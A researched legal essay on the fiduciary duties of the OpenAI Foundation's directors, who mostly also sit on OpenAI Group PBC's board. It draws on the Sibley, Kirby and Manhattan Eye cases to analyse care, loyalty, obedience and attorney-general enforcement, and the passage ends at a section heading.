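# The fiduciary duties of OpenAI Foundation directors

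## The OpenAI Foundation, its company and the directors they share

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware charity that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops ChatGPT and sells access to the models behind it. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also vote on the company's board, so they owe duties to both organizations. They must serve the Foundation's charitable purpose, but as company directors they must also consider investors' financial interests, which can conflict with that purpose.

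OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. On 28 October 2025 it completed a recapitalization, or rearrangement of ownership. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a business whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests. The two organizations share a mission, which the nonprofit stated in its 2024 *Form 990*, the annual return that American charities file with the tax authority: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

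### A corporation that nobody owns

The Foundation is a kind of nonprofit corporation that has no stockholders. In an ordinary corporation, stockholders put in money, elect the directors, share in the profits and can sue if the directors misbehave. The Foundation can own property, employ people and make a surplus, but it cannot pay that surplus out to owners. It must spend what it has on the purpose in its founding documents.

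The OpenAI Foundation's directors are fiduciaries. A fiduciary holds power over property or affairs on someone else's behalf, so the law forbids them to use that power for private ends. In the textbook case, a trustee who manages a child's inheritance can sell the house and move the money without the child being able to stop it, so the law makes the trustee act for the child's benefit. Directors of a business hold the same kind of power over other people's investment, and they owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. A charity has no stockholders, and its donors gave up their claim to the money when they gave it. Its directors therefore owe their duties to its purpose, and lawyers usually divide what they owe into care, loyalty and obedience.

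Stockholders watch directors because their own money is at stake, and they can vote, sell or sue. A charity's beneficiaries mostly cannot do any of this, and often do not know that they are beneficiaries. Delaware's attorney general therefore represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

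Jennings took up that role on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to turn the nonprofit itself into a for-profit company. Her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. A year later both declined to object to a revised plan, on conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three legal and policy advocates who had opposed the original plan, describes several conditions that let the two offices monitor OpenAI afterwards. Members of one Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorneys general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available at least once a quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights over the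 company, and must pay for the experts the attorneys general use to examine it.

Attorneys general regulate charities, though, and the company is not a charity. They can enforce the conditions that OpenAI accepted, but beyond those they oversee the company mainly through the Foundation, by asking whether its directors are using their powers over the company as fiduciaries should. How much attorneys general can do for the public therefore depends a good deal on what those powers are.

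### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation's most important power over the company is choosing its board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every company director and can replace any of them at any time, through special voting rights that no other stockholder has. It has this power even though its shareholding is well short of a majority. Jennings decided not to object on the condition that the Foundation have the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them.

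Stockholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's certificate of incorporation. The group worried that investors could use this power against directors they thought too devoted to the mission. That looks unlikely at present. The Foundation held 26% of the stock at the closing, so if every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to favor it. New share issues could shrink the Foundation's holding and make a removal easier, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

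Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit had full management control of the operating company, as Not For Private Gain stressed in a May 2025 letter. The company's own directors now manage it, and the Foundation has the lesser power of choosing those directors. The Foundation keeps a direct say over safety and security through a committee of its board that can halt the release of a model. On everything else, from pricing to lobbying, its influence depends on who sits on the company's board and whether the Foundation would remove them.

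A Foundation director who thinks the company's board has lost sight of the mission can propose to replace it, but most of the directors who would vote on the proposal also sit on that board. Not For Private Gain concluded that if the shared directors came to be loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep mission and commercial success moving together and "to avoid fragmented governance". That defense has some merit, because Foundation directors who never saw inside the company would find out about problems late, if at all. But they could get that information without having a vote on the company's board. Two Foundation directors already attend its meetings as non-voting observers.

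### What the Foundation owns

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contract that entitles its holder to buy shares later at a set price. The Foundation gets shares only if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years, and it gets more shares the higher the price is above that mark. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant covered when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal in November 2025, so outsiders could not work out what it was worth.

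The New York Times obtained the nonprofit's first tax filing since the recapitalization and reported on it on 1 December 2026, in an article quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in company equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. The $167 billion total makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. According to the Times, the stake had almost certainly gained value since the end of 2025, as investors valued the company more and more highly.

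The Foundation can spend very little of this yet. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or about 0.025% of its year-end assets, though it had held the new stake for only two months. But in October 2025 Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to limit the harms of AI. He has since spoken of $1 billion for 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). In June the Foundation was still looking for an executive director to run its grantmaking, so its part-time board was steering the charity as well as overseeing the company.

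Nearly all of the Foundation's fortune is stock in a single company, the one it is supposed to hold to the mission. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented this as an advantage because the Foundation can give away more as the company does better. Not For Private Gain saw a danger in the warrant in particular, because a payoff that depends on tenfold growth by a deadline gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when the public might be better off with caution. Both points are accurate, and the second also applies to the ordinary shares. Even a director with no seat at the company has some reason to want its share price to rise, so separating the two boards completely would not remove that incentive.

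Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity under federal tax law, so the stricter rules for private foundations do not bind it. Those rules ban most dealings between a private foundation and its insiders, and they generally limit the foundation and those insiders together to 20% of a business's voting stock. Some commentators assumed that the rules applied to OpenAI's nonprofit after its name change, but *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill, explains how and why it still qualifies as a public charity. Tax law therefore offers less protection than it would if the Foundation were a private foundation, and more depends on the general duties of its directors.

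### Who sits on which board

The Foundation's board had nine members when the recapitalization closed. Eight of them also joined the company's board, making them dual directors. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Three weeks after the closing, on 19 November 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) reported the departure of Summers, a former president of Harvard. That left eight directors, seven of them dual directors.

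Three people have joined since. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that two finance chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, would join both boards. On 9 September it added Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, to its own board. The Foundation says he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His was the latest board appointment on the Foundation's home page at the start of October, and no later departure or change of seat is known. On this basis, the board for December 2026 is as follows.

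| Director | Background | Foundation board | Company board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Head of the AI startup Sierra | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Member | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Member | Member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Oncologist, former head of the Gates Foundation | Member | Member |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Member | Member |
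| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners | Member | Member |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Member | Member |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Member | Member |
| Robin Vince | Chairman and chief executive of BNY | Member | Member |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Member | Observer, no vote |
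| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Member | Observer, no vote |

One of Jennings's conditions was that the Foundation have at least two directors without a seat on the company's board by the end of October 2026, one of them the chair of the safety committee. Christiano's arrival met it seven weeks early. OpenAI chose a newcomer, although its earlier statement that a second director would "transition" to serving on the Foundation's board alone had suggested that a dual director would give up the company seat. OpenAI had also added two dual directors over the summer, so the share of dual directors on the Foundation's board fell only slightly, from seven of eight to nine of eleven.

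The newcomer brings a different outlook. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He and Kolter can argue from such views at Foundation board meetings, but the nine dual directors can outvote them.

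OpenAI describes its directors other than Altman as independent. Under the attorneys general's conditions, a company director is independent if he or she is not an employee or manager and has no relationship or interest that could compromise his or her judgment, as the company's own board determines. The word can mislead, because a director can meet this test and still owe duties to both the Foundation and the company.

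### A morning vote and an afternoon vote

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering, a first sale of shares to the general public. The offering could come as soon as 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Suppose bankers advise the company that investors would pay more for the shares if the Foundation gave up part of its right to choose the board.

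In the morning, a dual director meets with the Foundation's board, which has to decide whether to agree. A higher share price would make the charity richer and pay for more medical research, but the Foundation would lose some of its control over the company, probably permanently. The attorneys general would be entitled to 21 days' notice. The director has to consider which choice better serves the mission, and during the meeting learns the lowest price the Foundation would accept.

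In the afternoon the same director sits on the board of the company, which is the other party to the bargain. The colleagues are the same, except that two of them can now only observe. On a question of safety or security, the director would again have to consider only the mission. On most other business, the director must balance the mission against the financial interests of stockholders. These include Microsoft and thousands of others with no charitable purpose, and they would like the Foundation to give up as much as possible for as little as possible. The director already knows the least the Foundation would accept. May the director use that knowledge, or even stay in the room?

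## Care, loyalty and obedience: what the law asks of a charity's directors

The rules that bear on those questions come mostly from disputes over hospitals and family foundations, and most were in place when OpenAI's founders registered a Delaware charity in December 2015. By then American courts had largely stopped judging the directors of incorporated charities as trustees, who are liable for ordinary carelessness and can hardly ever do business with their own trust. Courts instead applied the looser standards for business directors, but they still required a charity's decisions to serve its stated purpose, a requirement ordinary business directors do not face. Lawyers still disagree about how much this requirement adds, and much of the argument about OpenAI depends on that question.

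### Care

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to oversee the people who carry out their decisions. They may delegate work to a committee, an officer or an outside firm, but they must keep checking it.

The trustees of Sibley Memorial Hospital, a Methodist charity in Washington, barely oversaw its finances for about a decade. In 1960 they created a Finance Committee and an Investment Committee, but neither met until 1971. The hospital's administrator and its treasurer, a Mr. Ernst, ran its finances almost alone. Ernst kept large sums in checking accounts. One account that paid no interest usually held more than $250,000 and once grew to nearly $1 million. In 1971 over a third of the hospital's almost $4 million in investable funds was in checking accounts, and only about $135,000 was in securities. Most of the cash was at banks and savings associations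 where Sibley trustees also held posts.

Patients sued, and the federal district court in the District of Columbia decided the case, *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries*, in 1974. Judge Gerhard Gesell held that all five trustees on trial had breached their duty to supervise, though he found no plot to enrich the banks. Four of them had repeatedly accepted election to the Investment Committee without objecting that it never met, and all five had ignored the investment pages of the annual audits. In Gesell's view, a director who fails to check other people's negligence in this way commits a wrong of his own and is not merely an accessory to theirs.

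Gesell also had to decide how careful a charity's director must be. A trustee is liable for simple negligence, while a business director is often liable only for gross negligence, which is much worse than a mistake of judgment. He thought the standards differed because a trustee often only manages a fund, whereas a hospital's director helps run a working institution. He therefore took the corporate approach and found that Sibley's trustees had failed to meet even its more lenient requirement of honesty, good faith, and ordinary and reasonable care.

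Under the ruling, directors may also trust a specialist's judgment when they interpret a report, but they still have to get the report and read it. Delaware's corporation statute similarly protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, or on advisers whom the corporation chose with reasonable care, for matters they reasonably believe are within those people's competence. A director who cannot judge whether an AI model is dangerous can therefore rely on the people who tested it, as long as she finds out what they concluded and has no good reason to disbelieve them.

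The duty of care may demand more of directors in a complex charity than in a simple one, according to commentary in the American Law Institute's 2021 Restatement on charities, which Aprill and Horwitz (2025) quote in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*. The Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its Restatements summarize American law. Aprill and Horwitz add that directors who owe duties to two organizations create this kind of complexity, so everyone on the board has to pay closer attention, including those who sit on only one board.

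### When a court will leave a decision alone

Courts generally do not hold directors liable for a bad decision if they took reasonable care in making it. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the corporation. A challenger must disprove part of this, for example by showing that most of the directors had a conflict of interest or that the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. If the challenger fails, the court will not consider whether the decision was wise.

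The usual reasons for the rule are that judges know less about running an organization than its directors do, and that directors who had to pay for every failure would stop taking risks. The Supreme Court of Delaware ruled in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that courts can no more second-guess the wisdom of a charity's facially valid decisions than they can a business's.

Delaware courts also have two stricter standards, enhanced scrutiny and entire fairness, according to Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023). They use enhanced scrutiny mostly when a board resists a takeover or sells control of a company. They use entire fairness when directors with a conflict of interest have approved a deal. The burden of proof then shifts to the directors, who must show that both the process and the price were fair.

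Directors rarely have to pay damages personally for carelessness. In 1985, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of a railcar-leasing company grossly negligent for approving its sale in a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The legislature responded the next year by letting corporations add a clause to their certificate of incorporation, or founding document, freeing directors from damages for breaches of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gains. Corporations can also pay directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them.

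None of this stops a court from blocking a decision or ordering a board to change its practices, which is roughly what happened at Sibley. Gesell awarded no damages and removed nobody, even though trustees had neglected the hospital's money for ten years. He ordered the hospital to adopt a written investment policy and to make every new trustee read his opinion. For five years, the treasurer also had to give the trustees, before each board meeting, a list of the hospital's dealings with their institutions. Gesell was lenient because the five trustees were a small minority of a board that had failed as a whole, none of them had profited personally, and no court in the District had spelled out these duties before.

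### Loyalty

The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the charity ahead of their own interests and those of anyone else they serve. Taking the charity's money is an obvious breach, but Aprill and Horwitz are more concerned with directors who gain nothing personally and have another allegiance, such as a student on a university's board or a person who sits on the boards of two related organizations. These directors owe the charity the same loyalty as everyone else on its board, regardless of who chose them or why.

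At Sibley, trustees with posts at banks had voted for the hospital to do business with those banks. George Ferris, the chairman and main stockholder of an investment firm, urged his fellow members of the hospital's small Investment Committee to recommend hiring the firm. Another trustee negotiated the interest rate on a $230,000 deposit for the savings association he headed. Many of these deals did no measurable harm. The patients conceded that Ferris's firm charged a fair fee and did a good job, and Gesell found the terms of the hospital's mortgage from a group of local banks entirely fair.

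Gesell still found a breach of duty. Under *Stern*, a charity may do business with its directors' other organizations, but a director with such a link must disclose it to the people deciding on the deal. The director must also tell them how the deal could hurt the charity in ways they may have missed, and must otherwise stay out of the decision and not vote. Sibley had by then adopted a similar bylaw, which let a conflicted trustee briefly state a position and answer questions, because the trustee might know things that the others needed to know. Gesell thought it would be even better for the hospital to choose trustees whose institutions did no substantial business with it.

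Under such rules, a director on both sides of a negotiation could answer questions at the meeting but would have to leave the vote to colleagues. Sibley had plenty of other directors who could take that vote, but there were none in the leading Delaware case.

### The Kirby deal

In 1931 Fred M. Kirby set up the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a Delaware charitable corporation without stockholders. By 1985 its four directors were his grandchildren, and 80% of its assets were shares in Alleghany, a holding company his son had built up. Federal tax law penalizes private foundations that own too much of a business, so the Kirby Foundation had to cut its 15% stake in Alleghany to 2% by 1986. The OpenAI Foundation, as a public charity, does not face this pressure to sell its stake in OpenAI.

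Alleghany offered to swap American Express shares it owned for the charity's Alleghany shares, which would save Alleghany about $26 million in tax. Fred Kirby II was president of the charity's board and chairman of Alleghany, and his brother Allan sat on both boards. Their sisters, Grace and Ann, were not Alleghany directors, but like their brothers they held large blocks of its stock. All four people who decided for the charity therefore stood to gain if Alleghany got a bargain.

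Fred thought about hiring an investment bank to negotiate for the charity, but gave the job to the charity's longtime lawyer, Harry Weyher, and did not authorize him to look for other buyers. Alleghany hired Merrill Lynch, which demanded a discount because the charity had to sell and had no good alternatives. Weyher demanded a premium, arguing that Alleghany should share its tax savings. After several weeks they settled on market prices, and the charity exchanged 1,118,826 Alleghany shares for 2,062,940 American Express shares. Fred and Allan stayed out of the Alleghany board meeting that approved the swap, but voted for it a week later as directors of the charity.

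The deal reached the courts because the family fell out. Fred had secretly made his wife and children members of the charity, with the power to elect its directors, and in 1986 they removed his brother and sisters from the board. The three ousted siblings sued him. Charles Oberly, Delaware's attorney general, joined the case and also challenged the swap, which he blamed on all four siblings.

Oberly wanted the court to use trust law, under which a trustee who deals with the trust must generally show that the terms were fair and that the beneficiaries agreed after full disclosure. He argued that charitable trusts and charitable corporations exist for the same ends, so different rules would put form above function. The Supreme Court of Delaware replied that form matters because founders choose it. A founder who sets up a trust places the money under strict rules, while one who sets up a corporation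 gives it the money outright and accepts the more flexible rules of corporate law. Kirby had chosen a corporation, and the court thought his choice deserved respect. The court also doubted that the difference was large. Nobody can obtain the consent of a charity's unidentified beneficiaries, so even under trust law the outcome would probably have depended on whether the trustees could prove to a judge that the deal was in the beneficiaries' interests.

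Corporate law allows deals in which directors have an interest if somebody neutral approves them. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute set out how businesses could get that approval, but it did not cover a charity without stockholders, so the court adopted similar standards. Independent directors can approve the deal, or a court can review it, with the attorney general representing the beneficiaries. Fred and Allan had withdrawn from Alleghany's decision, which protected the deal from a challenge by Alleghany's stockholders. But they had still voted as directors of the charity, where they could favor the other side. The charity had no independent director who could approve the deal, so the court applied the entire fairness standard.

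The deal passed the entire fairness test. The court found that Weyher had bargained hard and had moved Merrill Lynch from a discounted price to the market price. It accepted that he had not looked for other buyers, because a public sale would have pushed the price down and a private buyer would have wanted a discount. It measured the fairness of the price against the charity's next best alternative, not against what the shares were worth to Alleghany, so the charity had no claim to the tax savings. It also did not fault the directors for doing without an investment bank's opinion. Entire fairness is a strict test in principle, but these directors met it with only the family lawyer and a single bidder. They did not have to put on a defense, because the trial judge had found the deal fair on the attorney general's own evidence.

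The court judged the deal under corporate law, but it also held that a charity's directors owe a "special duty" to advance its purpose and protect its property. This duty goes beyond what business directors owe, because a charity exists for a limited purpose. An action is ultra vires, or beyond the corporation's legal powers, if it poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's purpose or jeopardizes its assets. In a footnote, the court extended this rule to directors with no conflict of interest. Their approval of a transaction that clearly threatened the charity's purpose or assets would not be legally binding. An attorney general could therefore still challenge a deal that an independent committee had approved, though he would then probably bear the burden of proof.

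Two smaller points in the opinion bear on OpenAI. Fred had used the charity's shares to vote himself onto the boards of Alleghany, American Express and other companies, and the court saw nothing wrong with this unless it threatened or harmed the charity. So OpenAI Foundation directors probably do not breach their duties merely by choosing themselves for the company's board. The court also remarked that a fiduciary who profits personally from confidential information is disloyal even if nobody loses by it. That would stop a director from trading on what the Foundation's board discussed, but it does not settle whether the director may use the same knowledge to benefit another organization to which the director owes duties.

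Delaware's legislature rewrote section 144 in March 2025 to give business deals stronger protection when disinterested directors approve them. The original section did not cover charities, though the court applied similar standards to them. The change may therefore not apply to charities, especially since the court wanted closer review where a charitable purpose is at stake.

### Obedience

The duty of obedience requires directors to keep a charity to its purpose. Lawyers usually cite *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), a New York trial court case, for this duty. The hospital, founded in 1869, treated patients and trained specialists. In October 1998, a group of nearly all its doctors wrote to the board about what they called a crisis and asked for an independent review of the hospital's management. The board's president, Lindsay Herkness, pressed one of the doctors to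 get the letter withdrawn. According to that doctor, Herkness said "I'm going to sell the hospital" if it wasn't.

Three months later a cancer center offered to buy the property. The board hired a financial adviser, Shattuck Hammond, for $100,000 plus 1% of any deal, so it would earn more if the hospital was sold. The adviser told the board that the hospital had no value as a business but that the land was worth a great deal. On 22 February 1999 the directors voted unanimously to sell for as close to $45 million as possible, although an appraiser had valued the real estate at $46 million to $55 million. In May, with five directors present, they accepted $41 million from the cancer center and a property developer. The center would open a breast cancer facility in one building, and the developer would build apartments on the rest of the site.

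The directors planned to spend the money on clinics in poorer parts of the city, which they said would return the hospital to its original mission of serving the poor. But that explanation first appeared in the minutes two months after the vote to sell. Nobody had studied whether the clinics were needed or could cover their costs, and the board commissioned a business plan only after state health officials asked for one. Meanwhile Continuum, a hospital network, offered to keep the hospital running, cover all its losses for five years and invest at least $10 million if the existing directors resigned. Although the board was selling the hospital, the minutes of its May meeting record that it had not decided to close it. The judge, Bernard Fried, wrote, "One has to wonder exactly what the Board thought it was doing."

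New York law required the hospital to get a court's approval for the sale by showing that the terms were fair and reasonable and that the sale would further its purposes. Fried refused to approve it. According to LexPlug's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, a summary for law students, he reasoned that the duty of obedience obliges a board to put the charity's historic mission first, so selling its assets to pay for a new mission must be a carefully chosen last resort. The hospital then had to consider every offer and choose the one that best reflected its mission, as Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000) reported.

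The directors could not treat the hospital as a source of money for whatever good cause they preferred, even though none of them stood to gain personally from the proceeds and clinics for the poor are as charitable as eye surgery. Still, the case is weaker evidence for a separate duty of obedience than it is reputed to be. The board had also been careless, so Fried could have faulted it under the duty of care. He considered the hospital's purposes because a New York statute required him to, and his decision does not bind Delaware's courts.

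### Is obedience a separate duty in Delaware?

Many lawyers who advise charities treat obedience as a fiduciary duty. *Tackling the "evils" of Interlocking Directorates in Healthcare Nonprofits*, a law journal article, lists it beside care and loyalty and defines it as a duty to see that the charity carries out its mission and obeys the law. An article in Modern Healthcare (2006) traced the duty to the law of charitable trusts. It explained that care and loyalty mostly concern how a board makes decisions, while obedience concerns what the board decides, so a board can satisfy the first two and still do something disastrous. The article went too far in claiming that obedience makes boards accountable for bad outcomes, because a decision can serve a charity's purpose and still turn out badly.

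Corporate lawyers in Delaware count only two duties for directors, care and loyalty. *Tentative Draft No 1* (2022), from the American Law Institute's project on corporate governance, quotes the Delaware judge Travis Laster for this rule. Laster was writing about businesses, but since *Oberly*, Delaware's courts have generally judged charities' directors by corporate principles too.

The Institute's Restatement on charities includes the same two duties and makes serving the charity's purposes part of loyalty. Directors must act in good faith and in a way they reasonably believe to be "in the best interests of the charity in light of its purposes." According to the official commentary quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law*, directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, not to any particular person. Their beliefs about those purposes must be objectively reasonable as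 well as sincere. It may be best for a charity to close and give its assets to another charity that can serve the purpose better. Aprill and Horwitz agree that loyalty already requires all this. In their view, directors must advance the charity's purposes even at the expense of other goals or other organizations.

The Restatement's approach fits Delaware better. *Oberly* does not use the word "obedience", but the special duty it describes restricts directors in most of the same ways. Suppose that a charity's directors, who have no conflict of interest, study a proposal carefully for months and then vote to abandon the charity's purpose for one they prefer. The business judgment rule would protect a business board that changed direction in this way, but under *Oberly* the charity's decision would be void if it clearly threatened the charity's purpose.

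Whether the duty to follow a charity's purpose is part of loyalty or a separate duty could still affect whether directors owe damages. A clause in the charity's certificate of incorporation can exempt them from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Nor can it protect directors who knowingly abandon the purpose, because that is bad faith. Directors might instead misread the purpose honestly but unreasonably. The Restatement's wording suggests that this is a breach of loyalty, in which case they might have to pay. If it is a breach of a separate duty that the statute does not mention, they could argue that the clause protects them.

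### How far a vague purpose can bind

The Manhattan hospital's certificate named the diseases it was to treat, the city it was to serve and a school for specialists, so a judge could compare the board's plan with the certificate and see what was missing. It is much harder to compare a plan with OpenAI's purpose, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. One director could believe this purpose requires releasing a powerful new model quickly so that people can use it, and another that it requires holding the model back for a year. A court would probably find both beliefs reasonable and leave the choice to the board.

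The purpose does rule out some decisions. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general opposing OpenAI's original restructuring plan, stressed that the purpose describes a result rather than an activity. The letter, from legal and AI experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as having said that the true mission was for AGI to go well, not to build it. If that is right, directors cannot defend a decision just by pointing out that it helps OpenAI build AGI sooner. They also need a reason to think that people in general will be better off.

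The letter's main argument came from *Oberly*. The signatories argued that the nonprofit's control over the company was so important to its purpose that giving it up would be a "palpable and identifiable threat" and therefore beyond the charity's powers. They also argued that no amount of money could serve the purpose as well. OpenAI revised the plan soon afterwards, so no court had to rule on this. The argument was well chosen because it relied on something a court can establish from documents, whether a charity still controls a company, rather than on the disputed question of which products benefit humanity. A vague purpose is most likely to bind directors when a decision would deprive the charity of the means to pursue that purpose, however it is interpreted.

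A vague purpose also makes the board's records more important. Even when many decisions would be acceptable, a judge can check whether the directors considered the purpose before deciding and had evidence for their conclusions. The Manhattan board did badly on this too, because it recorded a charitable reason for the sale in its minutes only after the vote.

### Delaware's duties and California's assets

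American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's dealings with its own directors. Under this principle, called the internal affairs doctrine, directors do not face different duties in each state where the organization operates. The OpenAI Foundation is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties.

California courts treat a charity's assets as if the charity held them in trust for its purposes, and the state's attorney general supervises charitable assets there. OpenAI has its headquarters in California and registered with the attorney general's office in 2017. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent Attorney General Rob Bonta the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It argued that he could investigate and sue even though OpenAI was a Delaware corporation, because OpenAI had built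 up its assets in California and had little to do with Delaware.

The petitioners relied partly on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California court applied California law to a Delaware corporation. But that case concerned a business whose former chief executive said he was forced out for complaining about possible wrongdoing, so it gives little support for replacing Delaware's rules on the duties of a charity's directors. The long line of California cases on charitable assets gave the petitioners stronger support. Authority over charitable assets overlaps in practice with authority over directors' duties, because directors who let charitable assets go to private investors have probably also breached their duties to the charity. Because Bonta and Jennings acted together, no court had to decide where California's authority ended and Delaware's began.

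California's nonprofit statute is stricter than Delaware's case law when a director has a material financial interest in a deal. Unless the attorney general or a court approves the deal, the charity's board must approve it in advance, without counting the interested director's vote. The board must also find, after a reasonable investigation, that the charity could not have got better terms elsewhere with reasonable effort. The Kirby directors could not have met these conditions, because all four had an interest and nobody had looked for another buyer. In California, people the charity pays and their relatives may also make up no more than 49% of its board, a limit Delaware does not have.

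California has a milder rule for directors whose only conflict is that they sit on both boards. Aprill and Horwitz explain that a deal between the two organizations stands if the shared directors disclose their position and do not vote on it or, failing that, if the deal is just and reasonable for the charity. Shared directors may still take part in the discussion. California is stricter on voting than the model laws many other states have adopted, which allow some conflicted directors to vote after disclosure. But Aprill and Horwitz doubt that recusal can work at all when most of a board is shared. These provisions apply to charities formed under California law and do not automatically bind a Delaware charity, though California's attorney general could use them as a benchmark when he examines what has happened to a Delaware charity's assets.

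### Who may sue

The attorney general is the main person who can sue a charity's directors, but people inside the charity sometimes can too. In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, an earlier Delaware case, members of a charity challenged its grant of 55% of its assets to another charity. Fred Kirby's siblings had the right to sue him because they were directors he had ousted, though they lost. A bishop also had the right to sue after his fellow directors removed him from the board of a Sudanese relief charity. Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* summarizes the 2014 ruling, in which the Court of Chancery rejected his claim that they had breached their fiduciary duties. California's statute also lets the attorney general authorize an outsider to sue.

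A charity's beneficiaries can rarely sue its directors. Sibley's patients could because Gesell found that they had a "sufficient special interest" in how the trustees behaved, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Rules on Who Can Sue Are Constantly Evolving* (1998) recounts. A hospital's patients are a fairly small group whose stake differs from everyone else's. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, so a member of the public would probably struggle to claim a special interest on that basis.

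Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on attorneys general, who often lack money and staff. According to Aprill and Horwitz, those who do act concentrate on self-dealing, perhaps because it is easier to spot and prove than divided allegiance. Oberly argued in the Kirby case that beneficiaries should not have to rely on a public official's inclination and budget. The Supreme Court of Delaware replied that the law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting their interests. It added that an attorney general who does not challenge a deal between a charity and its directors has in effect ratified it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

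## What OpenAI's founding documents required of its directors, 2015 to 2019

An attorney general who wants to hold a charity's directors to its purpose must rely on the documents that define it. OpenAI's first such document was its certificate of incorporation, which had eight short articles and which Jonathan Levy filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The charity's lawyers sent copies of the certificate and the bylaws to California's attorney general as part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate required the directors to serve a public purpose, and the bylaws made them answerable mostly to one another. When OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it also bound the subsidiary to the charity's mission by contract.

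### The 2015 certificate

Article Third limited the corporation to charitable and educational purposes. Its specific purpose was "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence." The article said the technology would benefit the public and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning release it for anyone to use and modify. It did not mention AGI or safety.

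A director in 2016 could serve this purpose fairly easily. Almost any serious program of AI research for public benefit would have qualified, although the board could not have spent the money on an unrelated cause such as malaria nets. The open-source promise was weak because the words "seek to" and "when applicable" left the decision to the board. But the clause linked openness to public benefit, so a director who wanted to keep a model's code secret should have had a better reason than that rivals might copy it.

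The same article stated that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person." Article Fifth "irrevocably dedicated" the charity's property to the purposes in Article Third. No part of its income or assets could ever benefit a director, officer, member or any other private person. If OpenAI closed, whatever remained after its debts were paid had to go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for a public purpose.

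The bylaws still allowed reasonable fees for directors, and they required the board to check that the top officers' pay was just and reasonable. But directors could not sell the charity's property to insiders or investors for less than it was worth. They already had a duty under *Oberly* to protect the charity's assets, and Article Fifth put much the same duty in writing.

### Directors who chose one another

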